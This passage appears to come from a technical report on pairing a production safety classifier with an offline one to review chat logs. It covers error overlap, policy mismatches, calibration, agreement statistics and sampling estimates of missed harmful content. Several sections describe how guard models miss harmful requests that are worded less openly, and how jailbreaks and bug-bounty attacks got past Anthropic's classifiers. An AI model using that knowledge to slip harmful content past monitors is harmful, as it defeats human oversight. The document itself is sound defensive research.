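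Some items may be hard for any classifier, but researchers disagree about how much of the overlap this explains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and on this dataset difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attacks on a chat model and attribute much more of the overlap to difficulty, which they measured by how easily each attack succeeded without safeguards. The two results may not conflict, because human disagreement and attack success measure different kinds of difficulty.

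### Evidence from general language models

Much of the research on shared errors concerns general language models answering questions or judging answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

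Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and found that the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. This doesn't mean that two safety classifiers share 60% of their misses. A harmful item has only one wrong verdict, "safe", so two classifiers that both get it wrong always agree. For log review, the developer needs to know how often the second classifier is wrong when the first one is, which the 60% doesn't measure.

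Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that carries over more directly. For a choice between two labels with simple yes-or-no verdicts, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share that independent errors would produce. In the invented example, the observed share is 0.81 and the expected share is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so error consistency is 0.34. A value of zero would mean that the models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

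Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, though the researchers don't claim to have established a cause. If the same trend holds for safety classifiers, replacing both classifiers with newer, more accurate models would reduce the total number of misses but increase the share of remaining misses that the two have in common.

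*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to safety classification, because each model chose between two responses and some of the pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. On 300 such pairs, the error correlation was 0.60 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, and 0.29 among five smaller open-weight models. The three large models were right only 71% of the time on average, so part of the overlap may come from labels on which reasonable judges would differ, since every model that disagrees with such a label is counted as wrong.

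On RewardBench, a general test of preferences, the errors of large commercial models had a correlation of about 0.4 with one another but only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models. This is encouraging for a developer who pairs a small classifier with a large one, but the small models came from several developers and were right only about 66% of the time on those items, against 89% for the large ones. The developer can't infer from such unequal models how much the errors would overlap between two fine-tuned classifiers from one family whose recall differs by two points.

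These correlations also combine all errors, whereas log review depends on misses alone. False alarms may overlap less than misses. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that when models searched security logs for signs of intrusion, most rarely raised the same false alarm. It didn't compare misses this way, because a model that overlooks an attack often leaves no specific output to compare.

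### Safety classifiers that miss the same requests

The most direct measurement is in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026). Karne took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write versions of each that varied in how openly they stated the aim. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed that nearly all the versions still asked for the same thing. Gemma-4-31B-IT, a chat model from Google, refused 344 of the requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one. A safety classifier matters most on these softer versions, because the chat model doesn't refuse them.

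Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, then counted how many of the 344 requests it missed alone and how many each pair missed together. Subtracting one count from the other shows how many of the first classifier's misses the second would find:

| First classifier and its misses | Llama Guard 3-8B finds | Qwen3Guard 8B finds | WildGuard finds | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b finds |
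| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3-8B: 321 | – | 81 (25%) | 146 (45%) | 177 (55%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: 245 | 5 (2%) | – | 79 (32%) | 124 (51%) |
| WildGuard: 177 | 2 (1%) | 11 (6%) | – | 69 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b: 153 | 9 (6%) | 32 (21%) | 45 (29%) | – |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard come from different organisations and have different base models, yet Qwen3Guard finds only 11 of WildGuard's 177 misses. It flags 29% of the 344 requests, so it would have found about 51 if the two models' errors were independent. Karne also tested three monitors that read the chat model's internal activations. With thresholds adjusted so that each pair together flagged at most 1% of ordinary prompts, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests than they would have if their errors were independent.

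Karne traces the shared misses to wording. All four classifiers flag a request less often when it states the same aim less openly. To test this explanation, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions of requests, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard's flag rate on indirect requests that the chat model had answered rose from 26% to 100%, which is good evidence that it relies on explicit wording as a sign of harm. For the other classifiers, the evidence is mostly that their flag rates follow the same pattern.

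The largest model in this test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, is also the best second classifier. It finds between 39% and 55% of the others' misses, and it finds about as many of Llama Guard's as it would if the two models' errors were independent. It also reasons from a written policy before it gives a verdict, so size may not be the reason it does best. Karne reports that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, and therefore used the majority of three runs. Random errors lower its overlap with other classifiers, and running the same model twice might recover a few misses.

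A second classifier brings its own false alarms, so a fairer comparison is with a single classifier at a lower threshold. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together miss 108 requests and flag 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At about the same rate of false alarms, WildGuard alone misses more than 130, so its users would gain from adding the other model. But gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116, only 8 more than the pair, so most of the improvement over WildGuard comes from using a better classifier rather than from combining two. Adding Llama Guard to WildGuard isn't worthwhile, because it finds only 2 more requests, while slightly lowering WildGuard's threshold would find about 40 more.

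These percentages probably don't apply to all of a product's misses. Karne selected requests that the chat model answers when they are worded softly, and the classifiers handle soft wording badly. The overlap could be smaller for misses caused by unfamiliar languages, specialist terms or long inputs. Karne also tested only prompts, and a harmful response may be more explicit than the request that led to it.

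Training can remove some of these shared misses without a larger model. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of openness, the classifier's recall on requests that the chat model answers rose from 24% to 89%.

### Same family or different origin

A larger model from the same family is the convenient choice for log review, since it usually applies the same categories and returns its verdict in the same format. The argument for a model of different origin is that its errors should overlap less. The evidence for this is mixed:

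| Source | Task | Same family or company | Different family or company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SynthAVE* | Judging product labels | Error correlation 0.53 | Error correlation 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | Error correlation 0.40 (Gemini models) | Error correlation 0.42 (large commercial models) |

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. Some pairs within a model family apparently differed only in their prompt, which would exaggerate the effect of belonging to the same family. Hossain and colleagues predicted that smaller models would share more errors within a family than across families, but they found the reverse on RewardBench and confirmed the prediction only on another dataset. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement on wrong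 answers, which was already about 40% for models with nothing obvious in common.

Chat models show a similar mix. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and found 509 prompts that got a harmful response from at least one of them. All seven models failed on only 18 of these prompts, while all three Gemma models failed on 43 that no other model failed on. These models were answering requests, not classifying them, but the result is what one would expect if model families have some weaknesses of their own.

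A second classifier of different origin can also differ in unhelpful ways. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, largely because ShieldGemma's policy is narrower. ShieldGemma's different base model is an advantage when checking Llama Guard 3-1B offline, but its policy limits which misses it can find. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that safety classifiers perform considerably better in some risk categories than in others. A developer might therefore do best with a second classifier that is strong in the categories where the first is weak, even if its average score is unremarkable.

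None of these experiments compares a larger sibling with an unrelated model on the misses of one production classifier. A developer can make that comparison by collecting a few hundred known misses, setting both candidates to the same false-positive rate, and counting how many of the misses each one flags. With 200 misses and a true recovery rate of 60%, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The misses should come from user complaints or from people reading a random sample of conversations. If the developer found them with one of the candidates, that candidate would appear to recover all of them, and the test would exclude conversations that both it and the production classifier miss.

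## What it means when the two classifiers disagree

When the offline classifier flags an item that the production classifier passed, the production classifier may have missed something harmful. The two may also disagree because the production classifier has a narrower policy, a higher threshold or less of the conversation as input. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, for example, have different default policies, so they don't judge items by the same standard until the developer aligns those policies. Giving both classifiers the same written policy helps, though some still apply the categories they learned in training.

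### Five causes of disagreement

All the items in this table are harmless.

| Cause | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different policies | A chatbot recommends a cough medicine. One policy bans medical advice and the other doesn't mention it. | See whether both policies cover the subject, then rerun both classifiers with the same rules. |
| Different thresholds or calibration | Both classifiers give a joke about lawyers a score of 0.4. One has a threshold of 0.3 and the other 0.5. | Compare verdicts at thresholds that give both classifiers the same false-positive rate. |
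| Different input | A user building a baking-soda volcano writes "Now make it explode". One classifier reads only that message and the other reads the whole conversation. | Give both classifiers exactly the same text. |
| An error by either model | A user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and one classifier flags the question as violent. | Ask people to apply the written policy without seeing the verdicts. If they agree with each other, one classifier is wrong. |
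| An item on which informed people differ | A restaurant review calls the chef a clown, and the policy bans rudeness. | Ask several people who know the policy to judge the item independently. They still differ after discussing it. |

It makes sense to check the input first, because rerunning both classifiers on the same text costs almost nothing. Comparing policies and thresholds takes longer, and human review is the most expensive step. A developer who starts with human review may pay reviewers to find that one classifier never received the first half of the conversation. A disagreement can also have more than one cause, so one that persists on identical text may still disappear once the thresholds match.

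### Two lists of harms

Llama Guard 3-1B's 13 categories and ShieldGemma's four line up roughly like this:

| Llama Guard 3-1B | Closest ShieldGemma category |
| --- | --- |
| Hate | Hate speech |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit content |
| Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm | Dangerous content |
| Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation | Sexually explicit or dangerous content, in part |
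| Non-violent crimes | Dangerous content, in part |
| Defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections | None |
| None | Harassment |

Five of Meta's categories have no counterpart in ShieldGemma. If a developer runs Llama Guard 3-1B in production and ShieldGemma offline, log review will rarely find missed privacy violations, because ShieldGemma has no rule against them. But it will find bullying of individuals that isn't based on a protected characteristic. Meta's list has no category for such bullying, so these cases don't show that Llama Guard failed to apply its own policy.

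Categories with the same name can also be defined differently. *ShieldGemma* names inconsistent definitions of the same harm as an obstacle to comparing classifiers, and its own descriptions of hate speech are inconsistent. Its general definition covers age, veteran status and gender identity, but the hate-speech rule in its sample instructions omits all three. An insult aimed at veterans would count as hate speech under the definition, but not clearly under the rule.

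Google also wrote separate rules for prompts and responses. A prompt breaks the hate-speech rule if it contains hateful content or asks for it, while a response breaks the rule only if the chatbot produces such content. If a user asks for a racist joke and the chatbot declines, a production classifier that checks the response should pass the exchange, and an offline classifier that checks the prompt should flag it.

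Developers can change the policy text for either model, as Google did when it tested ShieldGemma on the OpenAI Moderation set with the dataset's own definitions. But a classifier may not follow unfamiliar definitions well, and the Bluesky results below are discouraging for Llama Guard.

### Thresholds and calibration

Two classifiers with nearly the same categories can still differ in how readily they flag content. In Fedorov and colleagues' English test, Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 9.0% of harmless items and the 8B version flagged 4.0%, so the two must disagree on at least 50 of every 1,000 harmless items. In French the rates were 1.2% and 3.6%, so for every 1,000 harmless items, an offline 8B model would flag at least 24 that the 1B model had passed. Someone would have to read those items to distinguish them from harmful ones that the 1B model had missed.

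Comparing the scores doesn't settle such cases, because guard models tend to be badly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They took each model's confidence in its own verdict, sorted the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

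ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 20 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 50% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 14%.

Llama Guard 3 had an average expected calibration error of 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4% on prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% on responses. An error above 10% usually counts as poor. The models were mostly overconfident. On WildGuardMix prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 gave most of its verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues didn't test ShieldGemma.

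The errors also vary a lot with the text being classified. Llama Guard 3's ECE on prompts ranged from 7.6% on one dataset to 33.4% on another. On responses, it was 17.1% when a Qwen model wrote them and 36.5% when Koala, an older chat model, did. Replacing the chat model may therefore change how often the classifiers disagree, even if both classifiers stay the same.

Liu and colleagues tested ways of correcting classifiers' scores without retraining. Temperature scaling, which worked better for responses, divides the model's raw scores by a number fitted on labelled examples, making overconfident probabilities less extreme. Every item stays on the same side of 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold don't change, but other thresholds become easier to interpret. Contextual calibration, which worked better for prompts, needs no labelled examples. It estimates how far a model leans towards one answer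 regardless of content and corrects for this, so it can change verdicts. Two classifiers can still apply different policies after either correction.

### Measuring agreement

Two classifiers nearly always agree on live traffic, because both pass almost everything. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are statistics that adjust for agreement by chance. Both have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

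This is also the form of error consistency, but kappa and AC1 compare the verdicts themselves, so a developer can calculate them without knowing the correct labels. They differ in the expected agreement. If the classifiers flag shares p and q of the items, and π is the average of p and q, then for safe-or-harmful verdicts

expected agreement for kappa = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

expected agreement for AC1 = 2π(1 − π)

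Suppose both classifiers judge 10,000 conversations:

| | Offline classifier flags | Offline classifier passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production classifier flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Production classifier passes | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The two classifiers each flag 1% of the conversations and agree on 98.8% of them. For kappa, the expected agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, which leaves little room to improve on chance, and kappa is only 0.39. For AC1, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and AC1 is 0.99. If the classifiers agreed equally often on a test set where each flagged half the items, both statistics would be 0.98.

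Gwet, a statistician, devised AC1 to avoid such low values, which many people regard as a defect of kappa. For log review, though, the low value is more informative. The classifiers share only 40% of their flags, and kappa is close to that figure when flags are rare, while AC1 mostly reflects the 9,840 conversations that neither classifier flagged. Neither statistic shows which classifier flagged the disputed conversations, so a developer should also record how many each one flagged alone, which here is 60 for both.

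### Disagreements about Bluesky posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how well AI models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. They collected 4,000 posts from 2025, in four groups of 1,000:

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Share that people judged unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
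| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disputes. They had first tried out the policy on 100 posts and written a shared codebook, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81). But they initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they finally judged unsafe. This can happen even with careful labellers when so little of the traffic is harmful. Most disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

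The researchers then gave general-purpose models the policy in varying detail. Two of these, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with each other at an AC1 of 0.78 on moderated posts and at higher values on the other groups. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the very high agreement on random posts largely to safe content. The 0.78 somewhat understates agreement for log review, because a post counts as disputed when one model calls it "sexual" and the other "porn", although both have flagged it. Adding detailed rules raised agreement between most pairs of models, while adding only the reasons behind the policy made little difference.

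To find out why the models disagreed, the researchers asked them to quote the rules that supported their decisions. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited similar rules when they gave the same label and rather different ones when they didn't. Quotations supplied afterwards may not show what determined a model's decision. Two researchers also compared the decisions themselves and often disagreed about which was better (a kappa of 0.27). One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat, while Qwen 3.5 treated it as political opinion. In disputes between "rude" and "safe", the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Their preference was clearer when Gemma 4 chose "sexual" and Qwen 3.5 chose "porn", with Gemma 4's label preferred in 89% of cases.

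Llama Guard 4 did much worse, even with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. The table compares it with its base model, Llama 4 Scout. The first three rows give recall, and the last gives the share of posts flagged.

| Posts | Llama Guard 4, Meta's policy | Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 42% | 50% | 83% |
| Moderated | 53% | 61% | 96% |
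| Near-moderated | 47% | 52% | 93% |
| Safe (share flagged) | 15.3% | 4.5% | 2.0% |

Replacing Llama Guard 4's policy removed most of its false alarms but caught few of the unsafe posts it had missed. It still passed many targeted insults and graphic images, although the new policy defined both as violations, and it passed some nudity as not explicit. Meta trained it to judge chatbot conversations, so social media posts are a hard test. Still, the result shows that two classifiers with identical instructions may not be applying the same policy. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier built to accept new policies, had the opposite problem, catching 96% of the unsafe random posts but flagging 34% of all random posts.

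The study also includes something close to log review. Bluesky's own system had labelled none of the 1,000 near-moderated posts. Gemma 4, given the full policy, flagged 88% of the unsafe ones, and 75% of its flags were correct. It therefore caught roughly 300 unsafe posts that Bluesky's system had missed and raised roughly 100 false alarms. On random posts, only 42% of its flags were correct.

Gemma 4 may have found these posts for reasons other than being a better model. Bluesky's automated labels come from a commercial image classifier with fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm, and human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Gemma 4 processed the text as well as the images and had no such thresholds. Bluesky might have caught some of the same posts just by lowering a threshold or examining the text automatically.

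### Disputed labels in test sets

A classifier can also disagree with the labels in a test set, and then either may be wrong. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a debate between instances of a language model to decide whether a response is harmful. The system first retrieves relevant passages from written policies. One instance then argues that the response violates them, a second defends the response, and a third acts as judge. The judge rates the policy violation and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline", and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

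Suleymanov and colleagues used the system to look for mistakes in existing test sets and give two examples from JailJudge, a set of attacks on chat models. In one, a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw egg. In the other, it offers to help with a fake news article meant to cause panic. JailJudge labels both responses safe, but Suleymanov and colleagues argue that both are unsafe under MLCommons policies.

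The labels look doubtful, but the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. If JailJudge's annotators worked from different rules, the labels may not be mistakes by its own standard. The diabetes case depends on a rule against false information, especially where it may cause public harm or panic, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that rule covers bad advice to one user. In the fake news case, the printed excerpt contains an offer to help but no article, so the verdict depends on whether an offer counts as encouragement.

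Another of their experiments isolates the effect of policy more cleanly. They ran the same debate with the same model on 300 JailJudge items, first with only the MLCommons policy and then with OpenAI's usage policies added. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.7%, so adding the policies must have changed at least 14 verdicts. A production classifier and an offline classifier could easily differ by that much if they used different policies, even if they were the same model.

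### When development and production follow different rules

Suppose a developer uses ShieldGemma, with its default rules, to filter a chat model's training data and Llama Guard 3-1B to check live responses. ShieldGemma removes much of the hateful and sexually explicit text but leaves in most instructions for fraud, which fall outside its four categories. The chat model may then learn to give such instructions, and only Llama Guard can block them. If Llama Guard has a recall of 80% on fraud, one in five of these responses reaches the user. Filtering the training data under the production policy would have reduced the number of harmful responses the model produced.

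The opposite mismatch makes the chat model less useful. If the training filter removes text that the product's policy allows, such as frank advice about bullying, the model may give bad answers that the production classifier would have allowed. The developer won't see this in the production classifier's error counts.

A release evaluation can also mislead by filtering responses with a stronger classifier than the product uses. Suppose a chat model gives 100 harmful responses to a set of test prompts. An offline classifier with 85% recall would let 15 of them through in the evaluation, but a production classifier with 80% recall would let 20 through, a third more. The offline classifier's false-positive rate won't match what users experience either.

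Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges a gap of this kind in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a public challenge, participants tried to get a chat model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. But the challenge used earlier classifiers. The ones in production are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic warns that they might therefore be less robust.

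Anthropic later tested the system it was about to release on successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The new system scored 98.3%, and an older one that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks scored 93.1%. This suggests that the smaller classifiers weren't weaker against known attacks. It can't show how long a new attacker would need, because a fixed set of prompts doesn't adapt to the system as a person would. Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) found several methods that worked, though most produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model would give.

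### What it costs to align the classifiers

The most basic remedy is one written policy for the whole product, with a table that maps each classifier's categories to its rules. The table also shows which rules a classifier doesn't cover. If the offline classifier has no category for privacy, the developer can leave privacy out of the comparison and check it some other way. Someone has to write the policy and revise the table whenever the rules or the classifiers change. Detailed policies also make classifiers slower and more expensive to run. In the Bluesky study, adding the reasons and detailed rules to the short definitions slowed Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to about 49 on posts with text and images. It also raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 on the full set of posts from $17 to $63. Llama Guard 4's results show that a developer also needs to test whether a classifier follows the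 new policy.

Setting both thresholds to the same false-positive rate removes another source of disagreement. The developer can leave the production threshold alone, measure its false-positive rate on a sample of harmless traffic, and adjust the offline threshold to match. With 10,000 harmless items and a rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the work is confirming that the sample is harmless, and the developer may need a separate sample for each language. The method also requires scores, which some software doesn't return. If a model is so overconfident that most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, a tiny change in the threshold can affect many items.

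Setting both classifiers to the same false-positive rate helps diagnose why they disagree, but it isn't necessarily the best way to find misses. An offline false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without blocking a user. Once the developer understands the disagreements, it can make sense to lower the offline threshold again and accept more false alarms to find more misses.

Human review can separate classifier errors from items on which people differ. Reviewers should see the written policy and the full input but not which classifier flagged the item, and two reviewers should judge each item separately before discussing it. They also need a way to record that the policy doesn't decide the case. Without one, they will have to guess, and the developer will count the guess as an error by one of the classifiers. The sample should include disagreements in both directions and from every important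 category. If two people spend two minutes each on 500 items, the work takes about 33 hours before any discussion, and some of the material will be distressing.

A "borderline" label keeps arguable items from counting as plain errors, but it helps less in production, where the developer still has to show or block the response. The label can also hide different problems. In CourtGuard, a response scores 4 if it clearly breaks the rules but poses little practical danger (3 + 1), or if it is middling on both (2 + 2). A developer who wants to find unclear rules would have to look at the two ratings separately. People can also use the label to put off difficult decisions, so someone has to review the borderline items and turn the recurring ones into rules.

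For release evaluations, the only complete remedy is to test the exact production system, with the same model file, policy text, threshold and method of assembling the input. Even compressing the model can change its error rate. Fedorov and colleagues report a false-positive rate in German of 6.0% for the standard Llama Guard 3-1B and 13.5% for the compressed version, so a developer who tested the standard model and shipped the compressed one would see more than twice as many false alarms in German as expected. Automated tests are easy to repeat after each change, but skilled attackers are expensive, and a developer may only be able to afford a large exercise occasionally. In that case, the published results should at least state how the tested system differs from the one in use.

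### Should the larger classifier overrule the smaller one?

A simpler approach is to accept the larger classifier's label whenever the two disagree. If the larger classifier is more accurate overall on the same items, it must be right in more than half of the disagreements, since those are the only items on which the two classifiers' accuracy can differ. For a developer with no time for human review, this is better than ignoring the disagreements.

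But a larger model that is right in more than half of the disagreements can still make many errors. In the comparison of Llama Guard 3-1B and 8B on WildGuardMix, the 8B model was right and the 1B model wrong on about 86 items, and the reverse was true on at least 38. The larger model was therefore wrong in at least 30% of the disagreements. If the developer treated all the 8B model's verdicts as correct, the 1B model's measured error rate would be wrong, and so would some of the training labels taken from those verdicts.

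The larger classifier may also be the less accurate one. Suleymanov and colleagues tested several classifiers on responses to nine kinds of attack, which three people had labelled under the MLCommons policy. ShieldGemma 27B caught 42% of the harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 caught 66%, with false-positive rates of 34% and 37%. Letting the 27B model overrule Llama Guard would have missed about another quarter of the harmful responses while only slightly reducing false positives. ShieldGemma's narrower policy probably explains part of this. The team may also have run the ShieldGemma models incorrectly, since the 9B model caught only 3.5% of the harmful responses and the 2B model 16%.

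Greater accuracy also doesn't help when the classifiers disagree because their policies differ. If the product allows medical advice and the offline classifier's policy bans it, the offline classifier can apply its policy perfectly and still be wrong every time it flags medical advice.

A better rule is to rely on the larger classifier only in categories where human review supports its decisions. After aligning the two classifiers' policy, input and thresholds, the developer can have people review 200 disagreements in a category. If the reviewers agree with the larger classifier in 180 of them, its success rate on disagreements is about 90%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That may be good enough for choosing which conversations to examine next, but a person should still read the conversation before the developer suspends a user's account.

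## Estimating how much the production classifier misses

When harmful content is rare, most of what an offline classifier flags is harmless, even if the classifier is fairly accurate. The fourth premise, that a developer can tell real finds from false alarms, therefore depends on how many flagged conversations people can read. Estimating the total number of misses is harder, because that total includes harmful conversations that neither classifier flagged.

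### A million conversations

Suppose a product handles a million conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The production classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It blocks 800 harmful and 4,995 harmless conversations and passes the rest. The offline classifier then examines everything that passed. It flags 60% of the misses, as in the earlier example of overlapping errors, and 0.5% of the harmless conversations:

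| | Production classifier passes | Offline classifier flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 200 | 120 |
| Harmless | 994,005 | 4,970 |
| Total | 994,205 | 5,090 |

The offline classifier's precision is 120 / 5,090, or 2.4%, so a reviewer would read about 41 false alarms for every harmful conversation found. That's still far better than reading passed conversations at random, where only one in 4,971 is harmful.

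The odds that a flagged conversation is harmful depend on how rare misses are and on how much more often the classifier flags them than harmless conversations:

odds after a flag = (misses / harmless items passed) × (recall / false-positive rate)

The odds here start at 1 to 4,970, and a flag multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.005 = 120, to about 1 to 41. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.012%, or about one harmless conversation in 8,300.

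With the same two classifiers, the precision of the offline review would be about 20% if 1% of conversations were harmful, and 0.24% if 0.01% were.

The example assumes that the classifiers raise false alarms independently. If they tend to flag the same harmless conversations, the production classifier has already removed some of the offline classifier's false alarms, so the offline classifier's precision will be somewhat higher.

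### Stricter thresholds and human review

The first row of this table repeats the example, and the other two show what stricter offline thresholds might do:

| Recall on production misses | False-positive rate | Real finds | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 4,970 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 0.05% | 80 | 497 | 14% |
| 25% | 0.005% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A classifier can achieve a false-positive rate as low as 0.05%, at least under a narrow policy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's defences against universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. It reports that the production system refused 0.05% of traffic. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. But a classifier for a few weapons topics has fewer borderline cases than one that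 also covers harassment and bad medical advice.

The strictest setting suits a developer who wants a few clear examples of what the production classifier gets wrong. It's a poor choice for finding as many misses as possible, since it fails to find 150 of the 200. It also tends to find the most blatant misses, which may be unlike the rest.

The alternative is to keep the looser threshold and have people read the flags. At two minutes each, 5,090 flags take about 170 hours, or roughly 85 minutes per real find. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the real finds and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. The reviewer then confirms 108 real finds and 99 mistaken ones, so just over half of the confirmed list is harmful. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks that list, about 97 real finds and 2 mistaken ones remain, for about seven more hours of work. This estimate is optimistic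 because both reviewers will tend to misjudge the same arguable conversations.

Grouping flags by user can also help. Anthropic expects someone who seeks a chatbot's help with a biological or chemical weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose a user has 20 conversations in the logs. If all 20 are harmless and the larger classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least three is about 0.013%. If all 20 are harmful conversations that the production classifier missed, at least three flags are almost certain. The developer could then review only users with three or more flags and see very few false alarms. But errors on one person's conversations are rarely independent. A novelist who writes about murder, for example, may trigger the same false alarm every day. The threshold also excludes anyone who asks only one harmful question.

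The fourth premise therefore holds for a developer who can staff the review, or whose policy is narrow enough for a very low false-positive rate. For a product with ten million conversations a day, the looser threshold would require about 1,700 hours of reading a day, so the developer could review only a sample.

### Sampling what the production classifier passed

Even perfect review of the flags finds only 120 of the 200 misses. To estimate the total, people also have to read some conversations that the offline classifier passed.

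The simplest method is for people to read a random 1% of the conversations the production classifier passed. That's 9,942 conversations, or about 330 hours of work. The true number of misses is 200, so the sample would contain two on average. Each miss found adds 100 to the estimate. About one sample in seven would contain no misses, and another one in seven would contain four or more, giving an estimate of at least 400. The standard error is about 141 misses. To reduce it to 20, people would have to read a third of all the passed conversations.

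A better method is to sample more heavily where misses are more common, then correct for the uneven sampling. Each miss in the sample counts as the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum over the misses found of 1 / (chance of selection)

If a conversation had a one-in-five chance of selection, it stands for five like it. In this example the developer divides the passed conversations into three groups by their offline score:

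| Offline score | Passed conversations | Misses | Chance of selection | Conversations read | Misses found, on average | Weight of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (flagged) | 5,090 | 120 | 1 in 5 | 1,018 | 24 | 5 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 50 | 1 in 20 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Low | 939,115 | 30 | 1 in 150 | 6,261 | 0.2 | 150 |

The reviewers read 9,779 conversations, slightly fewer than before, but find about 27 misses instead of two. The standard error falls from 141 to about 77. A purely random sample would need more than 32,000 conversations to reach the same standard error.

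Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, which contains the confident misses, harmful conversations that the offline classifier scores as clearly safe. In about four samples out of five, the reviewers find none of these, and the estimate averages 170. When they find one, the estimate rises by 150. Skipping this group would halve the standard error to 38, but the estimate would then leave out the group's 30 misses, and the standard error would be the same if there were 300.

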